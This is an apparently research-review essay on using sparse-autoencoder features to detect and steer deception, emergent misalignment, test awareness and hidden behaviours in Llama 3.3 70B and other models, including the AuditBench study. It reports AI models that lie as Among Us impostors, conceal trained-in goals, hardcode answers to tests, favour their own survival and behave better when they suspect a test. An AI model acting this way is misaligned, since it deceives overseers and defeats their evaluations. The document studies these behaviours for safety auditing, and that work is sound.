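The largest effects of deception features on Llama 3.3 70B come from *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025). The three researchers studied why language models sometimes claim to be conscious, a question with no agreed answer. They don't claim that any model is conscious. All three work at AE Studio, which has produced most of the research on Llama's self-correction.

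They gave Llama a prompt telling it to focus on its own focus and keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked whether it was subjectively conscious and told it to answer honestly. While it answered, they steered it with Goodfire features for deception and roleplay. In each trial they picked two to four of these features at random and gave them either all negative values, between −0.6 and −0.4, or all positive values, between 0.4 and 0.6. They ran 50 trials with negative values and 50 with positive ones.

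| Test | Features turned down | Features turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be conscious | 96% | 16% |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 44% | 20% |

In the first result, features for roleplay made claims to be conscious rarer. This is surprising, because if those claims were roleplay, the features should have made them more common. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be playing a role when it denies having experiences.

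The second test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Llama did better with the features turned down in 28 of the 29 categories the researchers could compare. They take this as a sign that the features may track honesty in general.

The TruthfulQA result is hard to interpret because the researchers don't give a score for Llama without steering. Steering may have made the model more truthful in one direction, less truthful in the other, or worse in both. Strong steering damages factual recall even when the feature has nothing to do with honesty. For example, steering with Goodfire's pirate feature at a strength of 1 made the model get many facts wrong. Four features at 0.5 add up to a vector as long as one feature at 1 if their directions are perpendicular, or at 2 if they point the same way. If the units match, the score of 20% could partly reflect this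 damage. The study doesn't include a run with equally strong, unrelated features, which would measure the damage.

The scoring adds to the uncertainty. A language model judged each answer truthful or deceptive using only the question and the answer, without the benchmark's reference answers. It had no category for honest mistakes, though most wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions are honest mistakes.

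The most natural objection to the consciousness result is that Llama's developers trained it to deny being conscious and steering merely weakened this training. Berg and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they turned the features down after three other openings: a task about Roman history, a prompt to generate ideas about consciousness, and no opening at all. None produced claims of experience. Second, they turned the features down and requested violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, with 20 trials per category. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, the answers averaged between 1.00 and 1.35, so general safety training had evidently not broken down.

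These controls don't rule out a narrower version of the objection, that steering weakens only the trained denial, and only after a prompt that already pushes towards affirming. Turning up the features also raised the average toxicity rating on the harmful requests from 1.00 to 2.05, more than one would expect if they affected only honesty.

Another study supports the worry about training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 235B and OLMo 3.1 32B report a concept that researchers insert into their activations. Removing the direction associated with refusals increased these reports. The researchers warn that someone could use the method to produce self-reports that are more convincing but unfaithful. They didn't repeat the experiment with deception features on Llama, and reporting an inserted concept is different from claiming to be conscious. But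 their finding shows that weakening a model's refusals can make it report more about itself without changing its honesty.

Another possible explanation is that the features affect what Llama talks about but not its honesty. With the features turned up, it called its words "a fabrication of awareness" and described itself as a machine maintaining an illusion, as one would expect if the features pushed the topic of pretence into the text. When the question is whether the model is conscious, talk of illusion reads as a denial. With the features turned down, the topic disappears and the model continues in the style of the opening exercise, with replies such as "Yes. I am here. Now."

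One of the six features that Berg and colleagues plotted individually has the same label, "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", as a feature that left Llama's lies in *The Secret Agenda* unchanged. If they are the same feature, steering it can change what Llama claims about consciousness but not whether Llama admits its role as a slug in the game. Berg and colleagues measured their effects more carefully, stating the numbers of trials and showing a clear difference between the two steering directions. But the game is the better test of honesty, because the researchers knew the true answer.

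### Two features that identify impostors

In the video game Among Us, a few impostors secretly kill crewmates, who try to identify them and vote them out. In their paper *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of the game for language models, with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave the models only the rules, without examples of deception or advice to deceive. The impostors invented their own cover stories, and the researchers could check whether a feature chosen outside the game would detect their deception.

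The paper's headline result, with scores of 95% or more, comes from probes on the activations of Microsoft's Phi-4. The features came from Goodfire's API. The researchers cite Goodfire's map of Llama 3.3 70B for these features, and they steered that same model. Because the probes and the features use activations from different models, their scores aren't a fair comparison of the two methods.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso took factual questions with correct and incorrect answers and added an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest. They selected the features that differed most between the honest and dishonest prompts, rather than searching the labels, and tested those features on the game. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen example of the other. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better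 than guessing.

A feature labelled as promoting honesty scored 0.967, and one for deceptive actions scored 0.851. Two features for discussions of manipulation scored 0.675 and 0.638, and several honesty features scored exactly 0.5. A feature for contexts involving deception scored 0.182 because it ranked the players the wrong way round, and reversing its ranking would give 0.818. The researchers suggest that it may respond to text that analyses deception rather than to deceptive text.

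These scores show that Llama's activations contain a readable signal and that the dictionary captures it. They are less useful for choosing a lie detector. The features all had plausible labels, and someone without labelled games could not have told which ones separate the players almost perfectly, which do not separate them at all, and which one separates them in the wrong direction.

It is also unclear what the features detect. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso scored them on how well they separated impostors from crewmates, which tests for a player's role. An impostor's instructions state that it is an impostor, so a feature could identify the role without detecting deception. The researchers acknowledge that their methods might work for uninteresting reasons such as this. They also found that impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication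 in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, found that deception in 1,100 games between language models mostly took the form of evasive, ambiguous statements, with few outright lies.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) introduces test data from the same game that separates lying from playing the impostor. It contains 6,464 statements by seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, divided equally into true and false statements by impostors and by crewmates, with 1,616 in each group. A feature that detects lying should score false statements from both roles higher, while one that detects the role should score all the impostors' statements higher. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers obtained all of their false statements by telling the model to assert a specific falsehood. Similar instructions produced 1,303 of the impostors' true statements. Goodfire's two features could be tested directly on this data, though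 a feature that responds to the added instructions could also do well.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used Goodfire's AutoSteer to steer Llama with the top features. Impostors behaved as usual at low strengths and began to hallucinate at higher ones. The researchers report no rates, so a small reduction in lying could have gone unnoticed here too. Still, the result is the clearest example of a feature that detects something without controlling it, because they had evidence that the features they used for steering activate on the relevant text.

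### Why reading a feature is easier than using it

A feature can be a good classifier without being useful for steering, because later layers may not use its direction to produce the output. If Llama's representation of itself as an impostor activates the feature and separately leads to the lie, the feature will detect the lie well, but suppressing it will not prevent the lie.

The labels may explain some of these failures. They are based on the texts that activate a feature, and those texts often mention deception without being deceptive. This accounts well for the inactive features in Gemma, for the feature that ranked the impostors backwards, and probably for some of the 100 features in *The Secret Agenda*. But it can't explain why steering failed in *Among Us*, which chose features by how they behaved on honest and dishonest answers. Better labels would help people find features that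 detect lying, but the evidence so far gives little reason to think they would be enough to prevent it.

The tendency to lie may also be spread over many features. Suppose the model lies 95% of the time, and that 20 features contribute equally to the log-odds of lying, which are ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. Each feature supplies 0.147. Switching one off leaves 2.80, and the model still lies 94% of the time. Switching off ten leaves 1.47, and it lies 81% of the time. Any one of the 20 is still a good detector if they all fire whenever the model lies.

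The results fit better with deception being spread across many features than with the labels being wrong. That would explain why single features failed and three together occasionally succeeded, and Goodfire had already found on Llama 3 8B that preventing a behaviour often takes several features at once. It would also explain why AE Studio's researchers reduced Llama's self-corrections by only about a quarter when they switched off 26 features. The explanation is hard to refute, though, because anyone can blame a failed experiment on the features it left out. A convincing test would suppress growing sets of features, chosen for how they behave during lies, and compare each set with random features of equal activity. If lying falls steadily as the set grows while the answers stay coherent, deception is spread out. If the answers become incoherent first, as they tended to in *The Secret Agenda*,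 the model probably also uses those features for other things.

The dictionary may also be part of the problem. Goodfire trained it on conversations between people and chatbots, where an assistant seldom has anything to gain from a strategic lie. If Anthropic's rule about frequency carries over, a concept would need to appear roughly 8,000 to 15,000 times in a dataset of 0.5 to 1 billion tokens to have a 50% chance of getting its own feature. Fiction and roleplay probably appear much more often than that, but knowing, self-interested lies by the assistant may be rarer. At least two of the six features that Berg and colleagues plotted are about roleplay. The dictionary may therefore have features for stories about deception and characters who deceive, while the model's own lies are spread across other features or fall in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

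However, the same dictionary contains a feature that separates impostors from crewmates with a score of 0.967, so it captures at least some of what is relevant. A wider dictionary might also make control harder by splitting deception into even more features that someone would have to find and suppress together.

The *Telling FIBS* data would allow a test that separates a bad dictionary from a harder problem. For Llama 3.3 70B's statements, researchers could average the activations at layer 50 in each of the four groups and calculate

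d = ½[(impostor, false − impostor, true) + (crewmate, false − crewmate, true)]

This gives a direction for false statements in which the effect of role has largely cancelled out, and it doesn't require a dictionary. If subtracting d made Llama lie less in new games while steering with Goodfire's features did not, the problem would be the dictionary. If d failed too, a larger dictionary would be unlikely to help, and researchers would have to look at other layers or give up on steering lies with a single direction. They would also need to test d on statements made without added instructions, since most of the truthful impostors and all of the lying crewmates were following an added instruction.

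## Repeating two closed-model findings on open models: misaligned personas and awareness of being tested

The deception studies chose features by their labels or by contrasting two kinds of prompt. OpenAI and Anthropic have also compared versions of the same model to find features that became more active as training changed its behaviour. OpenAI used this method to explain why some models turn malicious after training on bad advice, and Anthropic used it to study how a model behaves when it recognises a test. Other groups have tried to repeat both findings on open-weight models, but none of these attempts appears to have used a dictionary on a model with 70 billion or more parameters.

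### Bad advice and the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (gave it a short extra round of training) on insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause.

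They ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning, including one asking what it would do as ruler of the world. For each feature i they averaged the strength over all tokens outside the system message and calculated

Δᵢ = (average fᵢ after fine-tuning) − (average fᵢ before)

The researchers used the same dictionary for the model before and after fine-tuning, so feature i is the same direction in each. This works only if fine-tuning mostly preserves what the directions mean. They expected this to hold for a brief fine-tuning run but warned that longer training may need other tools.

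The researchers selected the 1,000 features with the largest increases, out of 2.1 million, as candidates. Since a feature can rise as a side effect, they steered with each one. They kept the ten that produced the most malicious answers in the original GPT-4o while making no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Turning the same features down made the misaligned models less malicious.

The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also fires on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a character. Several of the others concern sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned such characters from its pretraining text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these characters because they make bad advice more likely, and the model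 takes on the characters' other behaviour too.

The rise in the toxic persona distinguished all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their comparison. It was noticeable when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, whereas malicious answers appeared when 25% of the data was bad for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers call this a relatively straightforward case for auditing because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for.

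### Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, repeated the experiment on two much smaller models. They worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's similar work, so their post reports early results. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, both models gave misaligned answers to general questions, as in the original experiment.

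They chose features differently from OpenAI. They recorded the average activation at the last token before the reply in both the original and the fine-tuned model, and subtracted one from the other to get a vector δ. They then ranked features by the cosine similarity between δ and each feature's direction, and examined the top 200. For each model they present ten features that looked relevant to misalignment. Llama's include features for manipulation and scams, and an "evil persona" feature that fires on jailbreaks. The two Qwen features closest to δ both concern sarcasm.

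The similarities for Llama's ten features are low, between 0.079 and 0.134. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would typically score about 0.016, and the best of 131,072 random directions would score about 0.07. The ranking alone is therefore weak evidence for the lower-scoring features, and the case for them depends on the interventions.

Turning up the evil persona made Llama describe plans for mass destruction when it was offered one wish. Switching off all ten features at a single layer made misaligned answers from the fine-tuned models significantly rarer but did not eliminate them, and the models' answers stayed coherent. Arditi and Chen conclude that the features play a significant role in the misalignment but don't fully explain it.

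Fine-tuning on good medical advice also increased the activation of many of these features, though usually by less. The researchers found this surprising and suggested, with very little confidence, that chat training suppresses such features and that any further training partly undoes the suppression. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature distinguished much more clearly between models fine-tuned on good data and those fine-tuned on bad data.

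Arditi later repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds per model. All ten Llama features stayed in the top 200 every time, but only five of Qwen's ten did. Every run used the same dictionaries, however, and a dictionary trained from a different random start might divide the misaligned behaviour differently.

### Four models and a comparison with random features

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to Google's Gemma models and used a better comparison. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice and another on sound advice about the same subject, then subtracted the second copy's feature activity from the first's. This mostly cancels out features that become more active after any medical fine-tuning.

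They read the labels of the top features, picked about 30 per model and steered with each. The table shows the highest share of misaligned answers among 240 replies to eight open-ended questions. OpenAI graded GPT-4o differently, so the table omits GPT-4o's rates.

| Model | Dictionary width | Layer | Text the dictionary learned from | Worst rate after bad fine-tuning | Worst rate from steering one feature |
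|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 million | middle | 136 billion tokens of pretraining text | — | — |
| Gemma 3 27B | about 262,000 | 31 of 62 | Google's own | 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 131,000 | 20 of 42 | Google's own | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 11 of 32 | 500 million tokens, about 70% general and 30% chat | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 131,072 | 15 of 28 | the same mixture | 26.7% | 16.3% |

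(A summary in the paper gives lower fine-tuning maxima for Llama and Qwen, 22.9% and 24.6%, than its subject-by-subject results, which the table uses.)

Steering an aligned Gemma 3 27B with one feature produced misaligned answers more often than bad fine-tuning did. The feature fires on attempts to put a chatbot into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, much like OpenAI's toxic persona feature. Of the 126 features tested, 25 produced misaligned answers, but how much a feature's activity rose during fine-tuning didn't predict how well it steered. Comparing activity before and after fine-tuning can suggest candidates, but researchers still have to test each one.

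Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from the same top 200. These features almost never produced coherent misaligned answers. Their best rates averaged 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by label. Choosing by label therefore helped, though most of the chosen features had little effect.

Three of the four Llama features that worked had also appeared in Arditi and Chen's list. Both groups used the same Llama dictionary, so the agreement shows only that two selection methods gave overlapping results. The groups also described the features differently. Claude had labelled feature 130649 as grandiose and supremacist language, while Vetter and colleagues call it "Propagandistic Praise".

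Steering an aligned model towards misaligned behaviour shows that the direction is enough to cause the behaviour, but not that bad training works through that direction, which is OpenAI's explanation. Turning features down in models that are already misaligned comes closer to testing that explanation. Turning down one Gemma 2 feature, for megalomaniacal declarations, cut the rate of misalignment to about 1% in all three subjects, but the features that best induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to reverse it across subjects. The random-feature comparison covered only steering aligned models, so it can't show how much of the improvement would have come from strong steering with any feature.

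Turning up features that had become less active during bad training worked about as well. In Llama models fine-tuned on medical data, turning up a feature for claims about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers to test questions from 22.9% to 1.7%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a similar effect and describes such features as protective, unlike the persona features that drive misalignment. If so, bad training acts on at least two groups of features, and the toxic persona is only part of the mechanism.

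The open-model results also match OpenAI's less expected finding that fine-tuning on ordinary human writing doesn't readily cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated the persona features and fine-tuned models on the best matches. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, the rate reached 10.4% in one model, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random pages gave at most 4.0% in the same model.

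### What a test on Llama 3.3 70B would need

Emergent misalignment reappeared in every open model these two groups tried. The evidence that persona features explain it is good but incomplete, and covers models of up to 27 billion parameters. Neuronpedia hosts the persona dictionaries for the 8B Llama and the 7B Qwen, but there seems to be no equivalent work on Llama 3.3 70B or R1.

Goodfire's Llama 3.3 dictionary has some advantages for this because it was trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a chat dataset that contains many jailbreaks. Arditi and Chen found substantially fewer relevant features with dictionaries trained only on pretraining text than with those whose training data included chat. OpenAI still found its personas using pretraining text alone, perhaps because its dictionary was 16 times wider than Arditi and Chen's and was trained on about 270 times as many tokens.

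The layer is a bigger problem. Goodfire's dictionary was trained on layer 50 of 80 (63% of the way through the model). In Gemma 3 27B, Vetter and colleagues tried layers 31 and 40 of 62, and every feature that worked came from layer 31, not from layer 40 (65%). A negative result at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 could therefore be due to the layer's depth. Goodfire also removed some features for harmful content before release, and these might have included one for a villain's voice.

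### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the recognition of tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* makes the same kind of comparison on a model that nobody had deliberately made worse. Anthropic trained a dictionary on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It used the dictionary to compare an early snapshot with the final model. On scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the features that rose most included "Fake or suspicious content", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". A feature for mystical, often harmful AI characters fell, which fits OpenAI's account of personas.

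Over the same period, the model had become more likely to remark that a scenario looked like a test. If it behaves well partly because it recognises tests, good scores are weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. Anthropic checked for this by steering against ten features related to fiction, fakery or testing. It also used four steering vectors made from paired prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

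The main test had 100 prompts, each giving the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting incriminating files. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in over 80% of its responses and never took the bad action. Steering against any of the 14 directions made it mention this less often. With some directions it also misbehaved more, in at most 8% or 9% of cases, but with several it still never did. Steering with ten random features of equal size produced no misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of cases without steering.

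The result varied with the scenario. Misbehaviour rose to only a few percent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero on prompts about financial crime. Anthropic also found that, without steering, the features distinguished the early snapshot's good responses from its bad ones only slightly better than chance. This is weak evidence that they affect its natural behaviour.

Anthropic mentions two less interesting explanations. The steering might have impaired the model's reasoning, since in one case it deleted the files without its usual discussion. Or the directions might mix test recognition with ethics. Suppose a steering direction is

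v = t + βr

where t represents "this is a test" and r, perpendicular to it, represents refusing harmful requests. Subtracting αv lowers the refusal component by αβ, even if recognising a test has no influence on refusals. Random features don't rule this out, because few of them would contain much of r.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) makes this objection to steering studies in general. Its intervention on individual neurons partly restored a model's refusals while the model's remarks about tests stayed suppressed, so the two behaviors can be separated at least to some extent.

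### Open models, mostly with plain vectors

Published attempts on open models have relied mainly on directions made without a dictionary. The attempt closest to Llama 3.3 70B is *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which covers six models. The largest has 49 billion parameters and was derived by Nvidia from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers made a direction for test awareness by contrasting evaluation prompts with natural conversations, steered the models with it, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the replies showed awareness of being tested.

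*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of an effect on behaviour. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along a similar direction at three layers at once changed its behaviour on three tasks, and random vectors of the same size reproduced none of the changes. General accuracy fell modestly. In a related test, rewriting the prompts pushed the accuracy of a model's own answers about its situation below chance, but a probe on its activations still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. A model can evidently represent the difference between a test and real use without being able to report it.

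Other results are less favourable. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often models favour their own survival. Qwen3-30B-Thinking did so in 33.2% of cases without steering, 22.4% when steered against test awareness, and 27.0% when steered towards it. If recognising a test had been hiding the bias, suppressing that recognition should have raised the rate. Steering in either direction lowered it, which suggests noise or general disturbance, and the researchers warn about this model's high variance. They did not test steering on DeepSeek R1, describing it as not feasible.

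It is also unclear how specific such directions are to testing. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering gpt-oss-20b with features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its test awareness about as much as steering with features related to scheming. A direction can therefore change how a model responds to tests without representing the concept of being tested.

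Small models may also be poor subjects for this research, because a model that seldom recognises a test has little recognition to suppress. The self-preservation study reported steering results only for models whose reasoning showed awareness of being tested at least 1% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, mentioned a test in most of its responses. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes getting around this by training models to act differently when evaluated. Researchers can then check whether steering restores the behaviour they know the model has outside tests.

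Using models far smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, outside groups have partly repeated the finding that steering against test recognition can change a model's behaviour. They don't appear to have repeated the finding that features for fakery and fiction strengthen during post-training and that suppressing them affects behaviour. Anthropic's own plain vectors also raised misbehaviour, so the steering effect doesn't need a dictionary. The dictionary added a way to see which concepts had grown stronger without anyone naming them in advance.

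Repeating that part requires copies of a model from different stages of post-training, which Meta hasn't released for Llama 3.3. Olmo 3 32B is a better candidate, because the Allen Institute publishes versions from successive stages and Cywinski's dictionary already exists for its base model. OpenAI used a base-model dictionary on fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, so the same approach may work here, though someone would first have to check that the dictionary still reconstructs the later versions well. On Llama 3.3 70B, researchers could run the steering half now by turning down Goodfire's features for fiction and fabrication in the same kind of tempting scenario and comparing the effect with that of turning down random features of equal size.

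## Auditing and classification compared with simpler tools

OpenAI found the toxic persona while looking for the cause of a behaviour it already knew about. Someone auditing a new model usually doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with it, and the easiest way to find out is to talk to it. A dictionary is only worth using in an audit if it helps people find problems that conversation misses.

The most thorough test on Llama 3.3 70B is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers hid known behaviours in copies of the model and compared Goodfire's dictionary with other tools for finding them. Most of them work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.

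### 56 models with something to hide

The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies, but others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another hardcodes the expected answers to impossible programming tests and presents the result as a full solution.

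The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained transcript models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and document models on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning on replies with the confessions edited out or a method called KTO, which also penalized the original confessions. Applying every pairing of these training methods to the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

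In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that document models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this second stage and about 2% after KTO. For transcript models, the rate fell from about 9% to 1%. The current version of the paper describes correcting a bug that had taught some KTO models to write the user's next message. The figures from here on come from that version and differ slightly from the post's.

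The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always set system prompts for the model being audited and converse with it, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another model counted the run as a success if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. With 16 runs per audited model, each tool had 896 runs in total.

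### What the investigator saw of the dictionary

The researchers ran each model on 50 generic questions and recorded the activations at layer 50, where Goodfire had trained its dictionary. For each token, they kept the 50 strongest features and their labels, out of an average of 121 active features. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features whose labels were low-level or syntactic. It then scored how well the remaining features at each token fitted a common theme, and the researchers discarded tokens that scored below 0.4. They chose that threshold by testing on 12 of the models.

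The agent could request the resulting list but could not run the dictionary on text it chose. This is a serious limit for behaviours that depend on context. If a model treats Anthropic researchers differently, 50 generic questions may never activate anything related to that behaviour. No tool that read or changed activations helped the agent find it.

The filtering could also have hidden useful evidence. A token with one telling feature among unrelated ones looks incoherent, so the filter would remove it. Ranking by strength favours features that are strong in every chat, whatever the hidden behaviour. OpenAI avoided this with GPT-4o by ranking features by how much they had risen during fine-tuning. The researchers could have done the same, since they had the original Llama. They cite earlier work in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject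 of the training data much more accurately than prompting did.

### Prompting tools did best

The most successful tools got unusual text out of the model. Prefilling starts the model's reply with words the agent chose. User sampling makes the model write the user's message instead of the assistant's. Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, without any chat format. Each tool came in a basic version, which the agent operated itself, and a scaffolded version, in which a second model wrote up to 100 varied prompts and returned all the results.

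| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| chat alone | 35.5% |
| chat and the basic version of any of the three | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

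Sheshadri and colleagues write that the dictionary provided little benefit on any type of model. The paper's chart of all 13 configurations includes the dictionary's rate, which must be below 51.6% because they name the three scaffolded tools as the best overall.

If the 896 runs are independent, the standard error of a rate near 35% is about 1.6 percentage points. The scaffolded tools' lead is far too large to be noise, but a gain of one or two points from the dictionary would be hard to detect.

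Tools that read or change activations helped most on the easiest targets, the document models with supervised fine-tuning. Five such tools averaged 46.9% there, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. One of the five, honesty steering, scored 11 points below chat, so the other four averaged about 51%. The dictionary and the logit lens (which reads a middle layer as if it were the model's output) added little, so most of the gain must have come from steering vectors derived from prefilled confessions and from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

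On the KTO models, the five tools averaged 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than chat alone. Transcript models with KTO were the hardest to audit, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Each tool had only 224 runs on them, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

The KTO result surprised some readers, because the researchers had trained the models to withstand prompting but had not tried to hide the behaviours from tools that read activations. One commenter on the forum version of *AuditBench* called the result a "meaningful negative update" on this kind of interpretability for auditing. Another replied that it counts mainly against current methods, since much better ones may exist. The dictionary result supports this narrower reading, because the experiment tested one dictionary, at one layer, through one filtered list.

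### The case where the dictionary helped

One hidden behaviour is scepticism towards AI regulation, which appears only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. On the document model with supervised fine-tuning, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the dictionary. The list contained features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared.

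A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time in a single comparison. But the researchers picked this case from 56 models, and it was also one of the 12 they had used to set the coherence threshold. The effect is still likely to be real, because the labels are relevant.

Other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion succeeded in 15 each. The agent got a useful lead from the dictionary but could have got it more reliably from prompting.

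### Why good evidence didn't lead to more answers

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output without an agent. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the hidden behaviour and judged whether the output pointed clearly towards it. Some tools did well on this test but still failed to help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the gap comes from agents not using their tools. In two thirds of the runs where basic text completion was available, the agent never used it. Scaffolding helps because it automates the repetitive work.

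Tools can also distract agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They detected the model's deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but its concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which misled the agents.

The dictionary failed most clearly on the model that hardcodes test answers. The list included a feature relevant to this secret, labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never checked for hardcoded answers. A judge who knows the secret only has to recognize the connection, whereas the agent has to think of the secret among thousands of possibilities.

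The researchers acknowledge that a more capable investigator might make better use of the same list. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and with only one investigator, the poor result could be due to the dictionary or to Haiku. Running a stronger agent with the dictionary and with chat alone would show how much is due to Haiku.

### A dictionary from before the fine-tuning

Goodfire trained its dictionary on the original Llama 3.3 70B, but the 56 models are fine-tuned copies. Suppose fine-tuning changes a token's activation from x to x + δ. Feature i fires on the copy only if

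eᵢ · x + eᵢ · δ + bᵢ > 0

If a feature's score on the original model was −2 and δ adds 1, the feature stays inactive and the agent can't see the change. A change in a direction that no feature covers goes into the reconstruction error, which the agent never sees. Measuring the reconstruction error on the copies and on the original model would show how serious this is, without an auditing agent.

Some evidence suggests that a sparse autoencoder's training text affects how useful it is for auditing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier Anthropic experiment on a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Auditing agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the altered model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents that had shaped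 the model's secret. The researchers worry that an autoencoder like the first may work mainly as a complicated way to search the training data. Goodfire's autoencoder was trained on chat from 2023, so it resembles the one that failed.

This can't fully explain the poor result, though, because the activation oracles in AuditBench were also trained on the original Llama and were among the best tools that used activations. They read layer 40, however, so the difference in depth may have helped them.

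*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes a dictionary for new models. The method learns shared features from several models that researchers have already studied, and fits a single linear decoder to connect a new model to those features. It then trains a second dictionary on whatever the shared features fail to reconstruct, where unfamiliar behaviour should appear. The tests cover five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the AuditBench copies, a similar second dictionary could be trained on what Goodfire's dictionary misses.

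### Features against ordinary probes

Auditors can also use a dictionary to classify text, for example to flag conversations in which a model is being deceptive. An ordinary probe is a simpler tool for the same task. *Among Us* tested both, but on different models, so its results don't allow a direct comparison.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made that comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They used Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests with Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B. A probe on the activations calculates

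score = w · x + b

with weights w learned from labelled examples. For the dictionary version, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the k features, 16 or 128, whose average strengths differed most between the two classes, and calculated

score = Σᵢ vᵢ fᵢ(x) + b

over those features only. The strengths are calculated from x, so they can't contain information about the text that x lacks. They can also lose some. Writing x = x̂ + ε, the ordinary probe's score includes w · ε, the part that the dictionary failed to rebuild, and the features leave it out. Any advantage for the dictionary would have to come from its features resembling human concepts, so that a probe needs fewer or cleaner examples to find the right one.

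The researchers tested whether adding dictionary probes to other methods, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks, improved results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on new examples, once with dictionary probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, dictionary probes were selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered the average score. This can happen when an extra method looks best on the validation data by luck.

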